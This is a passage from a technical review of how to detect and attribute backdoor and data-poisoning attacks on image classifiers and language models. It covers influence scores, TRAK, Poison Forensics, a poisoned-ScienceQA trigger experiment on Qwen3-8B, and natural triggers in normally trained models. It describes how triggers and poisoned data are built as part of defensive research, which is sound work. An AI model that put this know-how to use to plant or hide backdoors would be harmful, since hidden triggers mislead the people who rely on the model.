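A stronger feature probably doesn't always make a better trigger, either. A feature's strength measures how much training on examples with that feature helps the network predict the labels of other examples with it. For stamped cars labeled "cat", a strong stamp is therefore an effective trigger. But photographs of a rare dog breed can help the network label others like them because the dogs have similar bodies and coats, which an attacker can't easily add to a picture of a truck. Similarly, photographs of cats in hats might help the network label others like them because the hats hide the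 same part of the face, even if adding a hat to a horse doesn't make the network label it "cat".

Setting 2 is a counterexample within the experiments. Its trigger worked 96% of the time but had almost zero strength in half-size subsets. Many natural features could have been stronger at that subset size without being better triggers. A trigger's effectiveness depends on the total rise in the margin from no poison to all of it, but the algorithm measures the slope at one point in between.

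A dataset can also contain several triggers. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) installed multiple backdoors in one model with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Only one of several equally large groups can be the strongest. The greedy search could still find others, as it found the hats in the small example, but it could also find natural subgroups.

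### The clean images that were removed

In the settings with 1.5% poison, the defender removes 5,000 of 50,000 images, and at most 750 of those removed are poisoned. Even if the ranking is perfect, at least 4,250 of the removed images, or 85%, are clean, and the false positive rate is at least 8.6%. In setting 2, where the poison rate is 5% and the defender removes 20% of the images, at least 75% of the removed images are clean.

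The 4,250 clean images are 17 times as many as the cats in hats. They had the highest scores among clean images, so they are probably not a random sample. If the scores work as intended, these images belong to groups whose members strongly reinforce each other, and some of those groups would be natural subgroups. Khaddaj and colleagues do not describe the removed images or report accuracy on particular subgroups, so the drop in overall accuracy could come mostly from a few kinds of image.

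All eight settings used poisoned datasets, and the additional results in the appendices come from the same eight attacks. The experiments therefore do not show how the scores look on an unpoisoned dataset. Like spectral signatures, the method removes a fixed number of images, so it would delete 5,000 even from clean CIFAR-10.

Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that the search would find natural groups there. They clustered the images in each CIFAR-10 class by their datamodel weights, and the images in each cluster shared distinctive visual features. They also found directions along which the weights varied and identified the training images that mattered most to each direction. When they retrained without those images, accuracy dropped on the test images furthest along that direction, so the groups affected what the networks learned.

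Small groups can also have large effects in clean data. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images examined, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images was enough to make networks misclassify the image. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Strong dependence on a few hundred training images is therefore common without an attack. However, these results do not give the strength of any natural group, so they can't show whether it would be stronger than a planted trigger.

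### Cost and cheaper estimates

Each of the eight settings took about a day on 16 GPUs, and each small network trained in about 40 seconds. Setting 2 needed another set of networks for the smaller subsets. The approach would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

Some of this computation may be avoidable. *ModelDiff* (2022), which uses datamodels to compare learning algorithms, obtained similar datamodels with a tenth as many networks. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways, so a defender might compute datamodels for a small model instead of the large one. However, the small model would have to learn the trigger as the large one does, and an attacker might choose a trigger that only the large model can learn.

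A much cheaper alternative is TRAK, which estimates the same kind of weights from a handful of trained networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output by a linear function of its parameters, using the gradient of the output on each example. The classification problem then becomes a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with the gradients as inputs.
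2. Compress the gradients with a random projection, which approximately preserves how similar they are to each other.
3. Use a standard formula to estimate how the logistic regression would change without each training example.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest, since most training examples should have little effect on a given image.

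For a single network, the score of training example i for image z is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) · (1 − p<sub>i</sub>),

where φ is the compressed gradient, Φ is the matrix of these gradients for all training examples, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the network gives to example i's label. The score is high if the two examples have similar gradients, after adjusting for directions common to much of the data, and if the network has not already fitted example i well.

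To compare TRAK with datamodels, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 new random subsets and checked how well each method predicted the order of the resulting outputs. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. TRAK's scores also correlated with datamodel weights for the same images, unlike the scores of the other methods they compared.

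In a blog post, Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that TRAK could be used to approximate feature strength, but they give no results. There are reasons to test the same search with TRAK scores in place of the datamodel matrix before relying on it. If a network has fitted the poison almost perfectly, 1 − p<sub>i</sub> is close to zero and the scores shrink, which could hide a well-learned trigger much as in setting 2. Setting small scores to zero could also erase an effect that is spread thinly over hundreds of poisoned images.

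*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the linear approximation causes substantial error, but that TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that ability. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but neural networks often have more parameters than examples.

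The closest tests of a search that needs less compute use influence estimates other than datamodels. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) uses influence functions to score every pair of training examples, then looks for the group whose members have the highest average influence on each other. Khaddaj and colleagues later used almost the same search. Both methods assume that poisoned examples affect each other more than clean examples do, so both could mistake a natural subgroup for poison if its examples strongly affect each other.

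*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a defense that needs only one training run. It applies to models that learn partly from unlabeled images by guessing their labels. The defense records these guesses after each pass through the data and uses them to estimate which images influence each other. It separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task tested. However, the attack was designed so that poisoned images mainly influence one another, which may make them easier to find this way than ordinary poison.

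Other tests of attribution methods on backdoors start from an output that the researchers already know is triggered. These include *Delta-Influence* (2024), *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) and the language-model experiments by Li and colleagues. The search for a strong group does not need a known triggered output, so these tests do not show whether TRAK could replace datamodels in that search.

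## Experiments that trace a triggered output with influence scores

The search for the strongest feature uses only the training data and the networks trained on it, so it may find a natural subgroup unrelated to any attack. An auditor who has seen the model fail can instead start from the failure, such as an image of a horse with a red square that the model labeled "cat". Training images of a rare dog breed should then get low scores because they have little effect on how the model labels this horse. The cats in hats should also get low scores, unless the failure involves a hat.

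### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from robust statistics to modern machine learning. It estimates, without retraining, how the loss on one input would change if a training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example).

L is the loss, and the query is the output under investigation, here the horse with the label "cat". The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

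- ∇L(example) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Giving the example more weight pushes the model's parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push into a movement, which is large where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.
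- ∇L(query)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query.

A negative influence means that giving the example more weight would make the query's label more likely. A stamped car labeled "cat" should therefore have a strongly negative influence on the loss for the horse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* explains that removing one of n examples is roughly the same as changing its weight by −1/n. With 50,000 images, removing an image with an influence of −500 would raise the loss on the query by about 0.01.

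The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so researchers replace H with an approximation that always has an inverse. They also avoid writing out the matrix, which would have 121 trillion entries for a network with 11 million parameters.

Influence functions can still give poor results. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) used them to trace a simple dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, and both precision and the share of poison found were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

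### Poison that the model has learned too well

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), avoids the Hessian. It uses copies of the model saved at several points during training:

TracIn score = Σ<sub>t</sub> η<sub>t</sub> ∇L<sub>t</sub>(query) · ∇L<sub>t</sub>(example),

where t runs over the saved copies and η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Each term estimates how much one step on the example would have lowered the loss on the query at that point. Here a positive score means that the example supports the output.

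Both formulas multiply by the gradient of the training example's own loss, which is close to zero once the model has fitted the example. Like TRAK's scores, this gradient contains roughly the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label.

Suppose a poisoned image has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.999. Its score is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.0009. An ordinary cat image has a similarity of 0.1, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.9. Its score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01, about 11 times as high. This problem is smaller for TracIn if it includes copies of the model from early in training. If one of those copies gave the poisoned image's label a probability of 0.5, the image's term in the sum would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

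*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its length. The score then depends on the direction of the gradients and no longer on how well the model has fitted the example. In the illustration, the poisoned image scores 0.9 and the ordinary cat scores 0.1.

Renormalization would also raise a well-learned natural subgroup in the ranking. If the query were a horse in a hat that the model labeled "cat", the cats in hats would rise for the same reason the poison does.

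### Examples that can replace each other

Influence functions can also underestimate an example's effect because they calculate H with the example still in the data. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins recalculate H without the example. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing the ordinary influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1. Leverage is high when few other examples constrain the same parameters. A leverage of 0.5 doubles the estimated effect, and a leverage of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

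In one test, they added a mislabeled copy of a test image to the training data, then trained a classifier to tell trucks from cars. The ordinary formula underestimated how much removing this copy would change the prediction, and the rescaled formula came much closer. All their experiments used logistic regression on fixed features of images, text or sound. They do not expect the method to be a secure defense against poisoning in general. The rescaling would also raise the score of an unusual but genuine photograph, such as the only one of a cat in a top hat.

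The correction helps little when a backdoor has hundreds of similar examples. Suppose one parameter responds only to red squares. Each of 250 stamped images adds one unit of curvature to the loss along that parameter, and a penalty on large parameters adds one more. H in this direction is then 251 with all the images, 250 with one removed, and 1 with all of them removed. The ordinary influences therefore sum to 1/251 of the true effect of removing all the images, and the rescaled ones sum to 1/250.

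Each stamped image seems almost unnecessary because the other 249 can replace it. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate is accurate when examples affect mostly different directions, but images that share a trigger don't meet this condition.

### Testing groups of examples

Shan and colleagues avoid this problem by testing groups of examples. They assume that if a group contains no poison, a model trained without it will produce the bad output at least as confidently as before, since poison then makes up a larger share of the data. Their method works as follows:

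1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer's parameters would change if the model learned to give every label the same probability on that example. This represents forgetting the example.
2. Use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by training it to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the original labels on all other data.
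4. If the loss on the bad output has not risen, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until there is nothing more to set aside. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

The first step also avoids the problem with well-learned poison. If a model with ten classes gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.999, training on that label pushes the model's score for "cat" by only 0.001. Training toward a probability of 0.1 for every class pushes it by 0.899.

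In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average loss on the bad output was initially 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the target label. After the model forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%). After it forgot the poison, the loss rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

The researchers ran the method on 1,000 bad outputs for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Average precision was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and the method found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poison. Four of the nine combinations used poison without a trigger, meant to change the label of one particular image. For the other five, the table compares the method with spectral signatures.

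| Attack | Spectral signatures: precision / poison found | Poison Forensics: precision / poison found |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 96.0% / 93.7% | 99.1% / 99.1% |
| Optimized pattern on faces | 93.1% / 89.8% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Real eyeglasses on faces | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
| Clean-label attack on a malware detector | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

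Spectral signatures do not use the bad output, which may explain part of the difference. The four image attacks in the table had a poison rate of 10%, compared with 0.5% in the running example.

The method also worked against the attack by Tang and colleagues, in which the trigger works only on certain images. The poison and clean images had overlapping representations, but their effects on the parameters still distinguished them. Precision and the share of poison found fell by less than 4%.

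The eyeglasses are the closest to a natural trigger because the photographs show real people wearing them, but the attackers labeled these photographs with the wrong person's name. In a natural version, one person would wear glasses in most of her photographs, and the model would mistake other people in glasses for her. Her photographs would be labeled correctly, but making the model forget them would still remove the error, so the method would probably flag them as suspects.

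Shan and colleagues tested their method on errors not caused by poison, using 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets and inputs that an attacker had altered after training to fool the model. The method classifies an error as not caused by poison if it cannot set aside either cluster in the first round, and it classified all of these errors correctly. But the ordinary mistakes were chosen at random, so few of them probably depended on one small group of training examples. An error caused by a natural trigger does depend on such a group, which makes it more like an attack.

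They also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs an error so that the method traces it to an innocent data supplier. A natural trigger might make this easy. Someone who knows that hats make the model predict "cat" could submit a picture of a horse in a hat as evidence of an attack, and the method might then point to whoever supplied the pictures of cats in hats.

### Three choices behind a score

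The attack by Tang and colleagues mixes poison with correctly labeled images that also contain the trigger. Li and colleagues measured how often attribution methods wrongly flag harmless examples of this kind, and found that the result depends on what exactly the auditor measures. They describe every influence score as the answer to a question with three parts:

- **The behavior measured.** For a language model, this could be the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the score for the answer it chose, or that answer's lead over the next best one.
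- **The intervention.** The example could disappear from the data or count slightly more.
- **The retraining process.** The model could take one more training step, train again from scratch, or move to the new minimum of the loss, as influence functions assume.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a simple image classifier, it was 0.41 between rankings based on loss and rankings based on the score for one label. It was 0.77 between rankings based on removing an example and those based on giving it substantially more weight, but only 0.04 between rankings based on taking one training step and those based on moving to the new minimum.

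### Poison mixed with harmless uses of the trigger

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from a collection called ScienceQA. Each question began with a line assigning it to a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set". The trigger was a note at the end about a "calibration protocol". The data contained:

- 500 poisoned questions from a review set, with the trigger and a wrong answer.
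- 500 harmless questions from a practice set, with the same trigger and the right answer.
- 4,000 clean questions without the trigger, half from each kind of set, with the right answer.

One poisoned question asks which of a mug and a gorilla is a living thing. The response correctly explains that a mug is not, then chooses the mug. Both the set's name and the note also contained a Greek letter that varied between questions, so the model could not just memorize a fixed phrase. After training, the model gave the wrong target answer to 80.9% of new review-set questions with the trigger. It answered correctly about 94% of the time on practice questions with the trigger and review questions without it.

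The researchers ranked all 5,000 examples by their estimated contribution to the wrong answers, removed the top 500 and retrained the model. The table shows averages over three runs. GradSim is a simpler variant of TracIn that uses gradients from only the final model.

| Method | Behavior measured | AUPRC | Harmless trigger examples flagged | Attack success rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
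| TracIn | Score for the answer | 0.872 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| TracIn | Lead over the next best answer | 0.782 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11.8% | 79.5% |
| GradSim | Score for the answer | 0.221 | 6.3% | 79.5% |
| TRAK | Score for the answer | 0.193 | 7.1% | 81.1% |
| Representation similarity | – | 0.492 | 21.2% | 56.8% |
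| Random selection | – | 0.105 | 10.2% | 80.9% |

When TracIn measured the score for the answer, on average about 421 of the 500 removed examples were poison and fewer than one was a harmless example with the trigger. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples lowered the attack success rate to 5.0%, barely below the 5.3% from removing TracIn's selection.

The loss on the whole response averages over every word, including a correct explanation, so the one wrong letter at the end has little effect on it. The loss on the explanation excludes the wrong letter, and TracIn did no better than chance when it used that loss.

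In another experiment, the researchers corrupted either the answers or the explanations. Measuring the corrupted part was better for finding the errors than measuring the other part. The auditor therefore has to know which part of an output went wrong.

Removing only the 500 harmless examples with the trigger left the attack success rate at 81.1%, so those examples did not cause the backdoor. Someone using representation similarity would have deleted them because they resembled the poison. The exact figures are uncertain because results for representation similarity varied a lot between the three runs.

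The auditor also needs a real example of the backdoor working. TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061 when the researchers looked for examples that supported the right answer to a triggered question, and to 0.308 when they used the wrong answer to the same question without the trigger.

### Results on other models

Results were similar on Gemma-2-9B, where TracIn with the answer score had an AUPRC of 0.855 and flagged 1.4% of the harmless trigger examples. This success did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, where TracIn's AUPRC was only 0.464 and it flagged 18.9% of the harmless examples, more than random selection, though this percentage varied widely between runs. Representation similarity did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUPRC of 0.626, but still flagged 15.3% of the harmless examples.

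The backdoor was weaker in Llama, with an attack success rate of 49%. GradSim, which did poorly on the other two models, nearly matched TracIn on this one, with an AUPRC of 0.448. A possible explanation is that when a model learns the backdoor well, its final gradients on the poison may be too small for GradSim to use, while TracIn also uses earlier copies of the model. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

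### Harmless examples that work against the backdoor

The harmless examples had the trigger but taught the model to answer correctly. In the running example, they are like horses and ships with red squares and correct labels, which teach the model that a square does not always mean "cat". Training on them should make the bad output less likely, so their influence has the opposite sign to the poison's. This could explain why TracIn flagged fewer of them than random selection did on Qwen and Gemma.

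The cats in hats are a harder case because they make the model more likely to answer "cat", just as poison would. If the model labels a horse in a hat "cat", the cats in hats may well be the cause. An accurate influence score should then rank them at the top, and better estimates of influence would make that ranking more likely.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows that influence scores can separate examples that cause a behavior from others that merely look similar, but it does not show whether the scores can separate a malicious cause from an innocent one. A closer test would replace the harmless examples with a natural subgroup tied to the target answer. For instance, 500 genuine questions might come from a publisher that prints the same note under each one and usually makes A the right answer. If the model then chose A whenever it saw the note, researchers could compare the scores of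 these questions with those of planted ones.

### Simpler tests on language models

Three of the same researchers had reported nearly perfect results a year earlier. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT). For each example, RepT takes the model's representation at the end of the prompt, which reflects what the prompt contains, and the gradient at the first word of the response, taken with respect to the representation instead of the parameters. The gradient indicates how the representation would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the representation and gradient into one vector and ranks the training examples by how closely their vectors match the direction of the bad output's vector.

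On three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RepT found backdoor poison with an AUPRC of 1.000, while none of the other methods scored above 0.113. RepT can also score individual words in a training example, which could help an auditor find the phrase responsible.

The clean data in this test came from a general collection of instructions, which would rarely contain the trigger by chance. Half of RepT's vector describes the prompt, so RepT could have identified much of the poison from the trigger alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of how RepT would treat harmless examples with the same trigger.

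However, the gradient half seems useful. In the 2026 experiment with corrupted answers, representation similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100. Adding information about both the training response and the output under investigation raised the AUPRC to 0.984.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combined influence scores with checks on content. They studied poison that makes a model write toxic, biased or false summaries without any trigger. Because this poison affects the whole model, they averaged each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents rather than tracing one bad output. They selected the examples with the largest effects, then used automatic tools to check whether each summary contradicted its document or had an unexpected tone. Precision was between 85% and 92%.

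The second step could avoid flagging some natural subgroups, since an influential example with an accurate summary may pass the checks. But a check on tone could flag accurate summaries from a source that writes more bluntly than the others.

Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that defenders without trusted data could build a clean set from the least influential examples. Such a set could leave out the subgroups that need protection. For example, if the cats in hats strongly affect the model, they would be missing from the data used to define what is normal.

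### Explaining an output with trusted examples

An auditor who has the finished model but not its training data cannot trace an output to its source. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure whether examples from a trusted set can account for the output:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its parameters while keeping the loss on trusted data low.
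2. Record each copy's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input, using the label that the original model gave it.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and on each trusted example rise and fall together.
5. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

If the model recognizes a new cat by its ears and fur, a change to the model that makes it worse at recognizing trusted cats should also make it worse at recognizing this one. If the model labels a horse "cat" because of a red square, its loss on the horse should change more independently of its loss on the trusted cats.

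The tests used language models that responded to a trigger with a hostile sentence. The new method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test, including one in which the attackers had trained the model to hide the difference between triggered and ordinary representations. In another test, the trigger was a user biography that implied the person was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982 in that test, while the best of four methods based on representations reached 0.761. An ordinary fact about a person can therefore act as a trigger and still produce a detectable difference.

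The score reported for image models rises as attack success falls and drops as the model loses accuracy. It is 0.5 if the defender does nothing and 1 for a perfect defense. With 5% poison, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier method 0.83. With 0.1% poison, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

The method can also flag inputs unlike anything in the trusted set, even when there is no backdoor. For example, it might flag a genuine cat in a hat if no trusted cat wears one. Adding a few cats in hats to the trusted set may not prevent this. If 5 of 100 trusted cats wear hats, and the new cat's correlation is 0.9 with those five and 0.1 with the others, its average correlation with the class is only 0.14.

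The auditor could instead look for the single trusted example with the highest correlation, which would be 0.9. But a horse in a hat that the model labels "cat" might also correlate strongly with the trusted cats in hats. The method would then treat the mistake as normal because trusted data can explain it, which would be correct only in the sense that nobody planted the trigger.

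## Observations of natural objects and patterns that act as triggers

Researchers studying a natural trigger have no list of poisoned examples to check a detector against, because all the training examples are legitimate. They have to find the trigger first, then work out what in the data could have produced it.

However, some studies that use the term "natural backdoor" use poisoned data. Some researchers look for patterns that change the output of an ordinary model trained on unaltered data, while others take real photographs that happen to contain a certain object, such as jeans, and change the labels. The relabeled photographs are dirty-label poison, so the backdoor is planted even though the object occurs in them naturally.

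### Searching ordinary models

The tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues describe is one natural trigger in unmodified ImageNet. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such triggers systematically. They downloaded 56 models, of which 40 classify images, 14 classify text and two analyze program code. They assumed the models were clean because of their sources, such as the official website of the machine-learning library PyTorch. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

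They used 20 published attacks as a guide to the forms that a trigger could take. For a small patch, the search goes as follows:

1. Choose a target label and collect some clean images, usually 300 for ImageNet or 100 for CIFAR-10.
2. Put a patch on each image x, which turns it into (1 − m)x + mδ. The mask m sets where the patch goes and how strongly it covers the image, and δ is the pattern on the patch.
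3. Adjust m and δ step by step to minimize

   loss on the target label + λk(patch size / β)<sup>b</sup>,

   where β is the largest size allowed, and λ, k and b are constants that control how heavily the search penalizes size.
4. Put the finished patch on the test images and measure the attack success rate.

A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same form. Size means the number of changed pixels for patches, and how much the image's features change for color filters.

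In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the target label for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In a text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the predicted label for 90% of film reviews. The table shows average results for 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Form of natural trigger | Average attack success rate |
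|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced by part of another | 99.95% |
| Faint changes across the whole image | 95.5% |
| Change of style | 89.8% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% |
| Patch that changes from image to image | 83.6% |
| Color filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

These averages use the most successful target label for each model. They also count test images that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the total. If all of those kept their label, warping moved only about 24% of the other images into the target class.

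The most successful form of trigger is also the least convincing, because a picture that is half airplane and half car has no single clearly correct label, so a model that labels it "airplane" has not clearly made a mistake. The total of 315 also depends on how widely the researchers searched. They tried five or six target labels per model, plus three to five pairs of classes, and would probably have found more triggers if they had tried more labels.

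Unlike the cats' hats, which are visible in 250 training images, these triggers are patches that an optimization procedure computed, and similar patches may not appear in any training image.

### Evidence that the data are responsible

Tao and colleagues considered three possible causes of these triggers: the training data, the network architecture and the training settings. To test the data's role, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers had success rates above 70% on these five, and the weakest still worked on about half of the test images. Since the search had not used the five networks, they had probably learned features similar to those of the first three from the same training data.

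The conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), counts 54 models and adds an experiment on subsets of the data. The researchers trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the images. The triggers they found for all three consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two networks 81% to 96% of the time.

This still doesn't identify the images responsible. Any two of the subsets share about 80% of their images. If 250 bluish images had caused the trigger, each subset would still have contained about 200 of them. The result would look much the same if the cause were spread over thousands of images.

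Architecture also mattered. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. But one trigger found on the transformer made it label 80% of dogs as cats, and made ResNet-50 do the same for 72%. The transformer's trigger contained recognizable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. Changes to the training settings mattered less. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) lowered success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked about half the time or more.

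The failure of warping also suggests that natural triggers come from the training data. Tao and colleagues explain that the twisted lines warping produces do not occur in real photographs, so a network would be unlikely to learn them.

These experiments support the view that natural triggers come from the dataset as a whole, but they do not trace any trigger to its sources. None of them removed particular images to see whether a trigger would disappear.

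### Why silhouette scores did not separate the triggered images

Tao and colleagues also tested whether activation clustering could recognize images with natural triggers. For each label, they calculated the silhouette score of a set of clean images and of a set that also contained triggered images. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets had high scores, which a defender would take as a sign of poison.

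The researchers argue that natural triggers exploit features the network normally uses. A planted red square trains the network to associate a new feature with "cat", so a car image stamped with the square can have a representation unlike that of any real cat. By contrast, a natural trigger for "cat" may produce some of the same activations as real cats. A dog image with this trigger could then have a representation close to those of real cats, leaving no separate cluster to find.

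The same explanation could account for the poor results of STRIP, a detector that blends an input with many clean images. A planted trigger tends to survive the blending, so the model keeps giving the same label, but natural triggers mix with the ordinary features of the other images. For patches that worked on every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of triggers in only three of 20 models (four in the conference version) when it rejected 1% of clean images.

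Tao and colleagues made the triggered images for their clustering test by stamping triggers onto test images. Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to find poison in training data, but these models' training data contained none. The result therefore shows that the method can miss triggered inputs, but not whether it would leave a natural subgroup, such as the cats in hats, in the training data.

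Because there was no poison to delete, Tao and colleagues tried to repair a model by retraining it on images with newly generated triggers. This lowered the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. Triggers that replaced half of the image still worked every time.

### Patterns found in the data first

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) looked for patterns in ImageNet that are strongly linked to certain labels. They used statistical controls to remove links that could be due to chance, then measured whether the remaining patterns changed models' predictions. They built the patterns from the statistics of the dataset, without adjusting them to fool a particular model. This avoids a weakness of Tao and colleagues' search, which can find patterns that exploit a quirk of one network.

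The controls are necessary because a large search always turns up some coincidences. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so testing 10,000 patterns against each means ten million comparisons. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 looks strongly linked by chance, the search produces 10,000 false leads. Researchers often shuffle the labels and search again. Any link in the shuffled data is a coincidence, so they can keep only the patterns with stronger links in the real data.

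The patterns that passed the controls changed predictions in a predictable way. Their effects were more specific to a label than those of generic image corruption and carried over to other architectures. This supports the idea that a dataset can contain natural triggers before anyone trains a model on it. But a pattern can make a label more likely without making it the model's first choice, so a predictable shift is weaker evidence than a high attack success rate.

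Attribution is easier to test when researchers start from a pattern in the training data. They can rank the training images by how strongly the pattern appears, remove the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and check whether the effect weakens. With a patch that an optimizer computed, it is less clear which images to remove.

### Real photographs with changed labels

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), wanted to make it easier to study triggers that are physical objects. An earlier dataset of this kind had only about 3,000 photographs and had taken months to collect. They realized that public datasets already contain many photographs with two or more objects, which researchers could relabel. Their method has five steps:

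1. List all the objects in each image. Open Images, a large public collection, already has such lists, and software can produce them for ImageNet.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each kind of object. Connect two objects if they appear together, and give the connection a weight equal to the number of images that contain both.
3. Choose as the trigger an object that appears often and alongside many others. Several standard measures of how central a point is in a graph can identify candidates.
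4. Among the objects connected to the trigger, choose a large group that rarely appear with each other. Otherwise, the model might learn to associate one of them with the target label instead.
5. Use images of these objects without the trigger as clean data. Give the images that do contain the trigger the target label.

In one example from Open Images, the trigger is jeans and the classes are scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles. Each class appears with jeans in 81 to 268 images. A photograph of a guitar keeps its label unless someone in it is wearing jeans.

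The relabeling creates the backdoor. In the preprint *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), models trained without the relabeled images never gave the target label in response to the trigger. Natural triggers could still be common, because the method tends to select objects that appear with many classes. A natural trigger is more likely to be an object that appears mostly with one class, as the hats do.

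### When finding most of the poison barely weakens the attack

The preprint also tested existing detectors on these backdoors. Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poison and spectral signatures found 65%. Yet removing everything that spectral signatures flagged lowered the attack success rate by only 4% on average.

Activation clustering may have done badly because the poison was so varied. In the jeans example, the poisoned images would show guitars, scarves and motorcycles, with jeans of different colors in different parts of the picture. These images share a label and an object but may not form one tight group in the network's representations. The researchers argue more generally that physical triggers violate the assumptions about trigger behavior that defenses rely on. They wrote in the preprint that such triggers resist all defenses designed for digital patterns, but changed "all"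 to "most" in the published version.

They do not explain why removing 65% of the poison had so little effect, but one likely reason is that too much was left. Their main tests of the attack used a poison rate of 20%, which would be 200 images in a dataset of 1,000. If the filter finds 65% of those, 70 poisoned images remain. If it follows the usual rule of removing 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, it removes 300 in total, and the 70 make up 10% of the remaining 700. Tran and colleagues' attacks worked on CIFAR-10 at one-twentieth of that rate, although a varied physical object may require more examples than a colored pixel.

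The effect of poison also levels off, as it did with the trigger that Khaddaj and colleagues' datamodels missed. Removing many images may then make little difference until too few remain for the network to learn the trigger well.

A natural trigger could survive filtering in the same way. If a filter deleted 65% of the cats in hats, about 88 would remain, which might be enough for the model to keep associating hats with cats. In that case, the defender would have lost 162 legitimate images without removing the trigger. A trigger's survival therefore doesn't show that the deleted images were irrelevant to it.

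### Whether planted triggers are more extreme

A planted trigger might have an unusually strong link to its label even if it works in the same way as a natural one. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that planted trigger words correlate with labels far more strongly than benign words do.

A z-score is one way to measure such a link. If a feature appears in n examples, p is the share of these examples that have a given label, and p<sub>0</sub> is that label's share of the whole dataset, then

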